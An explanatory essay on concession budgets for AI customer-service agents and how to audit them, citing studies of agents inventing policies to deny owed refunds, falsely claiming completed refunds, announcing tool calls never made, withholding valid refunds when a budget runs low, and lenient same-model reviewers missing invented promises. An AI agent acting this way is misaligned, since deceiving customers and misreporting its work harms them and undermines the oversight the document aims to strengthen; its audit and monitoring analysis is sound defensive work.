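The conversion is the useful part for a concession budget because, unlike pricing a store credit or an upgrade, it needs no guess about what the customer would have done. But the formula has gaps. For example, the assistant checks whether the seller can deliver in time, but the formula doesn't reduce the margin for faster delivery, so a buyer who has used up the discount can ask for express shipping at no recorded cost. The formula also ignores the risk that the buyer never pays.

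LoMASA doesn't keep a running total of discounts. It checks each quote from scratch, so a customer who places 20 orders of $10,000 could get 8% off every one. Each discount may be reasonable, but together they would come to $16,000, with no limit on the total. Capping each customer's total discounts would require the ledger and reservations that LoMASA leaves out.

One of its safeguards would suit any agent that makes offers. Before a message goes out, code compares every number in it with the numbers the system has calculated, and holds the message for the salesperson if any don't match. None of 100 test messages contained an invented figure. The check allows any whole number up to ten, because messages often contain small counts, so it would miss an unauthorized promise of a $10 credit. A shop that gives small credits would have to check amounts of money separately.

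### Agents that know their budget

A firm that caps total concessions also has to decide whether to tell the agent how much is left. An agent that knows it has $6 left can avoid offering a $30 credit, but it may also give away the $6 more readily. No published trial seems to have tested whether showing an agent its remaining concession budget changes its offers, so the evidence comes from other kinds of budgets.

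The best controlled comparison, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), tested ways to limit the questions an agent asks users for information. It ran eight models on shopping and customer service tasks under three conditions: no limit, an instruction to ask sparingly, and a stated and enforced limit of one to three questions. It measured the burden on users with a score that counted each question and added more for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking.

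| Version | Reduction in burden on users | Task score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 49.4 |
| Told to ask sparingly | 16% | 47.0 |
| Limit of three questions | 36% | 46.6 |
| Limit of two questions | 52% | 45.4 |
| Limit of one question | 73% | 42.3 |

The enforced limit of three questions saved more than twice as much as the instruction did, with almost the same task score. This supports enforcing a concession cap in software instead of asking the agent to be careful. The result doesn't show whether knowing the limit helped, because the agents with an enforced limit also saw it in their instructions.

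Zhang and colleagues also had to separate optional questions from required ones, such as identity checks, which didn't count towards the limit. This distinction resembles the one between concessions and remedies a firm owes. A language model sorted the questions and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. A 9% error rate may be tolerable for questions, but a firm that wrongly refused or paid one refund in eleven would soon have legal or financial trouble, so it should use order records where it can to decide which refunds it owes.

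In price negotiations, a larger budget made AI buyers less careful. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI buyers haggle with AI sellers over real products, with budgets from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. All buyers had instructions to get the lowest price. The average price reduction was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, and buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

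Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with little money can only close a deal at a low price. The models are also old now. But the risk still applies to service agents. An agent told it has $25 left may stop looking for a $10 solution, and a customer may get it to reveal the figure.

Agents can learn to use information about a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that saw their total and remaining allowance of steps, text or calls to other software during training. They became better at finishing tasks within the allowance, even with limits they had not seen in training. They also generally used more steps and text when the stated allowance was larger. This may be sensible for computing, since extra work can improve the answer. But if agents treated a concession budget the same way, raising the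 cap would raise spending even on customers who would have been content with less.

Without such training, agents judge their budgets poorly. *BAGEN* found that five leading models were consistently too optimistic about what they could finish with the resources they had left, and that stronger models were only somewhat better at judging this.

The wording that accompanies a budget figure also matters. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) presents a display that lists how many calls an agent has made to each tool and how many remain, followed by the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources." A firm that used the same instruction for store credits would be encouraging its agent to spend them.

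A visible shortage of money could also lead the agent to deny customers what they are owed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in simulated service jobs such as retail refunds and insurance claims. Each model first answered a neutral question about whether the customer was entitled to a remedy, then dealt with the customer under private instructions that favoured the company's preferred outcome but never told it to lie. The researchers counted a model's later false statements as lies only if it had answered the first question correctly.

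Under pressure from a business goal, some models rarely lied, while others lied in several kinds of service job. In one illustration, the agent invented a policy about opened packages to deny a customer the refund to her card that she was owed. The pressure didn't come from a shrinking budget, so the test doesn't show that a budget display would have the same effect. It is still a reason to tell the agent explicitly that owed remedies don't use up its allowance.

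A firm can also hide the balance from the agent. If the agent proposes a $15 credit, the program reports only whether the offer fits the balance. The agent then has no figure to aim for or reveal, although it may waste a few turns on offers that fail. To compare the two arrangements, researchers could run the same ServiceBench complaints with the balance shown and with it hidden, enforce the cap in both cases, and use one cost table to price every credit, discount and discretionary refund.

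## How concessions are audited

An audit of a concession budget checks whether the shop recorded everything its agent gave away and priced it correctly. The auditor needs the conversations and the finance system as well as the ledger, because a promise the agent never recorded doesn't change the ledger's total.

### Matching three records

Companies compare the order, the delivery record and the invoice before they pay a supplier, a check accountants call three-way matching. A concession audit compares the conversation, the ledger entry and the payment in the same way. The case number links the conversation to the ledger entry, and the entry number links the entry to the payment. If the agent promised a $30 credit, the conversation, the ledger and the finance system should all show $30, and the ledger should also show the cost of $19.20. An offer the customer ignored needs no matching payment.

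| What the auditor finds | Likely meaning | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| A promise with no ledger entry and no payment | The agent made an offer outside the cap | Decide whether to honour it and record its cost |
| A promise and an accepted entry, but no payment | The payment request failed | Look up the entry number, then pay |
| A promise and a payment, but no entry | Someone issued the credit without using the program | Add the cost to the total and close that route |
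| An entry and a payment, but no conversation | A manager issued the credit, or an employee credited a friend | Ask the approver for the reason |
| One entry and two payments | A retry paid the customer twice | Record the loss and fix the request numbers |
| A payment marked as owed that the order record doesn't support | The agent booked a gift as an owed remedy | Count it as a concession |
| A refused claim that the order record does support | The agent withheld an owed remedy | Pay the customer |

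For payments marked as owed, the auditor should look for a reason in records that the customer can't write to. In one task by Sadon and colleagues, a customer wrote in a comment on a support ticket that the company had already approved a 20% service credit. The staff's own record showed that it hadn't, but a ledger entry that cited the comment would still look well documented.

In tests, agents often promise payments that they don't make. Advani (2026) examined failed agent runs on τ²-Bench in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent told the customer that it had completed an action, such as a refund, when the database showed otherwise. That is about one in ten of all runs in those two industries. In telecommunications, where the simulated customer could check some of the results, this happened in only 3% of failures.

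The auditor can sometimes find a problem just by counting tool calls. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, one model made no tool call in 660 of 1,452 customer service conversations. In one conversation, it announced a look-up or check in seven consecutive replies and never ran one. The software around the model might have discarded its calls, so a shop that saw this pattern would need to check both the model and the software.

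### How many cases to check

Suppose the shop closes 10,000 cases in a month and an auditor checks 300 of them, chosen at random. If a share p of all cases contained an error, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

Suppose an agent grants 10,000 concessions a month and an auditor checks 300 of them at random. If 1% of all the concessions were errors, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample. An auditor who finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of concessions checked. If the auditor finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Even a 1% error rate would mean 100 bad concessions a month, and the auditor can learn little from the sample about how much they cost.

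Auditors are more likely to catch expensive errors if they sample payments in proportion to dollar value. Suppose the finance system lists 2,000 credits and refunds that total $30,000, including a $600 refund that the shop didn't owe. A random sample of 100 payments has a 5% chance of including that refund. The auditor could instead number the dollars from 1 to 30,000 and examine the payment that contains every 300th dollar, starting at a random one of the first 300. This method also selects at most 100 payments, but every payment of $300 or more contains at least one of the chosen dollars, so the auditor is certain to examine the $600 refund. A $150 payment has a 50% chance of being selected, and a $15 payment has a 5% chance.

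Sampling by value, which picks ledger entries in proportion to their recorded cost, works badly for concessions that the shop has underpriced. An item listed at $5 that really costs $20 is a quarter as likely to be picked as it should be. A favour that nobody recorded can't be picked from the ledger, so the auditor also has to read conversations, especially those without a ledger entry. If 1% of those conversations contain an unrecorded promise, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

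### Software that reads the conversations

Reading 300 of 10,000 conversations is typical for a call centre. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that human evaluators usually review less than 5% of calls. A language model can read every call, but it will miss some promises.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how many. They gave agents requests such as setting a reminder or arranging a call back, then used a model to extract every promise about the future from the replies. Fixed rules decided whether the agent had the tools to keep the promise and had called one. The researchers compared the results with 400 human labels:

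| What the software looked for | Share of its flags that were right | Share of real cases it found |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contained a promise | 94% | 69% |
| Replies with an impossible promise, a promise without the necessary tool call, or a false claim of completion | 69% | 92% |

The two people who labelled the replies agreed almost perfectly on the outcomes, so the task isn't very ambiguous. But the software had already flagged half of the replies they labelled, which can make its misses look rarer than they are in ordinary conversations. Also, none of the requests were for money.

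If the 69% detection rate held for the shop, and 200 of its 10,000 conversations contained an unrecorded promise, the software would find 138 and miss 62. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 9,800. The auditor would then read 236 conversations instead of all 10,000, and 58% of those 236 would contain an unrecorded promise. The auditor should still sample the conversations that the software passed. A random 300 of those would contain about two missed promises on average.

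Models do worse when they have to judge whether a whole conversation went well. Advani measured how often five models ranked a false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no model scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. The models tended to believe agents that sounded confident. A simple statistical program that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Newer models may do better than these five, which date from 2024 and 2025.

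The instructions to the reviewer also matter. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a program inserted single errors into correct runs at a simulated refund desk, and a small model reviewed the results. When told to check each step, the model caught all 100 refunds that the agent had made without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount, and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. But it rarely noticed an invented promise in the agent's final message. Of the four promises tested, it caught one, an apology with a voucher, in all eight cases, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. In one of those three, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, which appeared nowhere in the records.

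The inserted errors were also tidier than real ones. When a model ran the refund desk itself, a rule-based program found faults in 13 of 60 runs. In a later test, the same reviewing model, again checking each step, caught only six of those 13.

The shop should therefore give the model a narrow job, such as listing every amount, favour and date that the agent promised. Ordinary code can then compare the list with the ledger and the finance system. Sadon and colleagues similarly advise firms to treat an agent's statement that a task is done as a claim, and to check the system itself.

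### A reviewer built on the same model

If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, it may accept the agent's mistakes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate identical work as more correct when it appears to be their own, and that extra reasoning doesn't remove the bias. The shop can reduce this risk by presenting the conversation as another agent's work, but two copies of a model may still misread a policy in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. The lenient supervisor in Anthropic's shop shared a model with the agent it supervised.

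A second model can help with the audit. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may have come from the second reviewer's capability rather than its independence. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

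A capable model from another provider is therefore a sensible reviewer, but a person should still read a sample. The shop can also test the reviewer by adding conversations with known errors. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted promises, its true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted promises need varied wording, since Mohammadi's reviewer did well on one sentence and badly on three others.

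The reviewer shouldn't see information that has no bearing on the case. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells call-centre software, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real conversations. When they changed details that should not matter, such as the employee's name or the customer's status, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the answers changed, depending on the model. Information about past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of answers. A reviewer that knows the agent made few errors last month may check its work less carefully.

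### How long to keep conversations

Customers mention addresses, illnesses and family matters when they complain, so an archive of conversations is a privacy risk. UK and EU data protection law forbids firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Automated review adds to the risk because another system handles the data. In Sadon and colleagues' tests, 18 of 19 models sent sensitive information to the wrong audience at least once. The shop can remove names and addresses before the review, which also stops the reviewer from reacting to them.

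Keeping summaries instead of conversations would protect privacy better but could omit the promises the auditor is looking for. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) includes a test of whether a summary reports the agent's promises correctly. The test doesn't check for missing promises, so a summary that left out a $30 credit would pass. If the shop kept only the promises software had extracted, it would lose any the software missed.

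A reasonable compromise is to delete most conversations once the credits have expired and the complaint period has ended, and to keep a random sample for longer. Some disputes will still arise after the conversation has been deleted. The Air Canada decision came 15 months after the chatbot's statement, and a firm that had deleted the conversation by then could not have checked the customer's screenshot against it.

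### Correcting the cost table

Records can match perfectly while the prices in the cost table are wrong. The auditor should compare the listed cost of each concession type with what the shop later learned. Suppose the table assumes that customers use 80% of their store credit, but they actually use 95%. If each dollar they spend still costs the shop 80 cents, a $30 credit costs

30 × 0.95 × 0.8 = $22.80

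| Concession | Assumption in the cost table | What the records show | Listed cost | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 store credit | Customers use 80% | Customers use 95% | $19.20 | $22.80 |
| Express shipping | 25% goes to distant addresses | 50% does | $9.00 | $12.00 |
| Product upgrade | 20% displace a sale | 10% do | $11.00 | $7.00 |
| Trial month | 25% would have paid | No comparison group yet | $5.50 | $5.50 |

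At 200 credits a month, the error in the first row costs the shop $720. After the corrections, the credit and the trial month together cost $28.30, which is over the $25 cap, so the agent can no longer offer both. But it can combine the discount, the upgrade and the trial month for $22.50.

The auditor should calculate the share used only from credits whose expiry date has passed, because customers may still spend the others. The estimate is also less certain when there are few credits. If customers used 95 of 100 credits in full and let the rest lapse, the true share is probably between 89% and 98%, so the 80% assumption is too low. If they used 19 of 20, the range would be 76% to 99%, and 80% might still be right.

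### Signs that the budget is distorting decisions

The auditor should also compare the mix of concession types before and after a limit changes, measured in dollars per 100 cases so that growth in sales doesn't distort the result. The comparison should include refunds marked as owed, even though they don't count toward the cap. Suppose the shop lowers its cap and concessions fall from $900 to $700 per 100 cases, while owed refunds rise from $2,000 to $2,200. The agent may have relabelled $200 of gifts as owed refunds, or the shop may have received a bad shipment. Reading a sample of the new refunds would help the auditor tell which. Keeping some randomly chosen cases under the old cap would help more, because a bad shipment would raise owed refunds in both groups.

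Similar customers should get similar treatment. The auditor can group cases by complaint, delay and order value, then see who received the most in each group, much as Castle Battery's managers compared pocket prices across accounts. A wide gap within a group may mean that the agent gives in to persistent customers, but bad records can also cause one. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) describes government contracts where the highest and lowest prices for the same product sometimes differed by more than 1,000%, partly because sellers had submitted inaccurate data. To test for unequal treatment directly, the shop could replay a complaint with only the customer's name changed and compare the offers.

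Refusals need a separate check because they involve no payment. The shop should record each refusal and how much of the budget was left at the time. Suppose the agent refuses 18 of 900 valid refund claims while plenty of money remains, and 18 of 300 when the daily budget is nearly gone. The refusal rate rises from 2% to 6%, which is unlikely to be chance. A low balance is no reason to refuse a valid claim. If the agent can see the balance, the shop could hide it and check whether the difference disappears.

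### What GSA's auditors found

The longest record of such audits comes from the US government. Before GSA extends a seller's contract, its Inspector General's auditors may compare the seller's transactions, usually from one year, with the discounts and concessions the seller disclosed. *Major Issues from Multiple Award Schedule Preaward Audits* (Goco, 2016) reports that in the 42 audits of fiscal year 2014, 33 sellers had submitted outdated, inaccurate or incomplete information. Eighteen had no adequate system for tracking and reporting their sales under the contract, and 12 had charged the government more than the agreed price.

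These audits expose errors but don't seem to prevent them. In an earlier memorandum with the same title, Stehney (2015) reported that 83%, 69%, 84% and 77% of disclosures were deficient in fiscal years 2010 to 2013, respectively. GAO, Congress's audit office, had reported similar problems in the 1970s. These percentages may not apply to all sellers, since the 2014 audits covered contracts with average expected sales of about $155 million.

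The losses were also concentrated. In the 2013 audits, one contract accounted for more than half of the $895 million that GSA could have saved with accurate disclosures. Under one part of that contract, the government's average order was more than 17 times as large as other customers', but its average discount was about 9% smaller. Sampling by dollar value is meant to find cases like this.

The Inspector General's office says its audits have historically identified at least $20 in savings for every dollar they cost. However, GSA doesn't obtain all of those savings. For the audited contracts that GSA had extended by the time of Goco's memorandum, contracting officers negotiated $93 million of the $221 million in savings that the auditors had recommended. Stehney reports that GSA officials agreed with every saving recommended in the 2011 audits but obtained only 36% of the money.

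Collecting more data hasn't solved the problem so far. GSA is replacing sellers' disclosures with reports of individual transactions, but 73% of the sales reported for fiscal year 2025 by early June were unusable, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2025). For services, 98% of reported sales could not be matched to anything on the contracts. In an earlier audit, all 23 contracting officers interviewed said they had never used the data to evaluate or negotiate prices.

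A shop would have the same trouble if its staff could type "courtesy gesture" into the ledger as a concession type. The ledger should accept only types that appear in the cost table, with a separate code for new favours that someone must price within a few days. To make sure someone acts on the audit, the shop could give each version of the cost table an expiry date. When a version expires, the program would charge credits at face value until a manager approves new costs.
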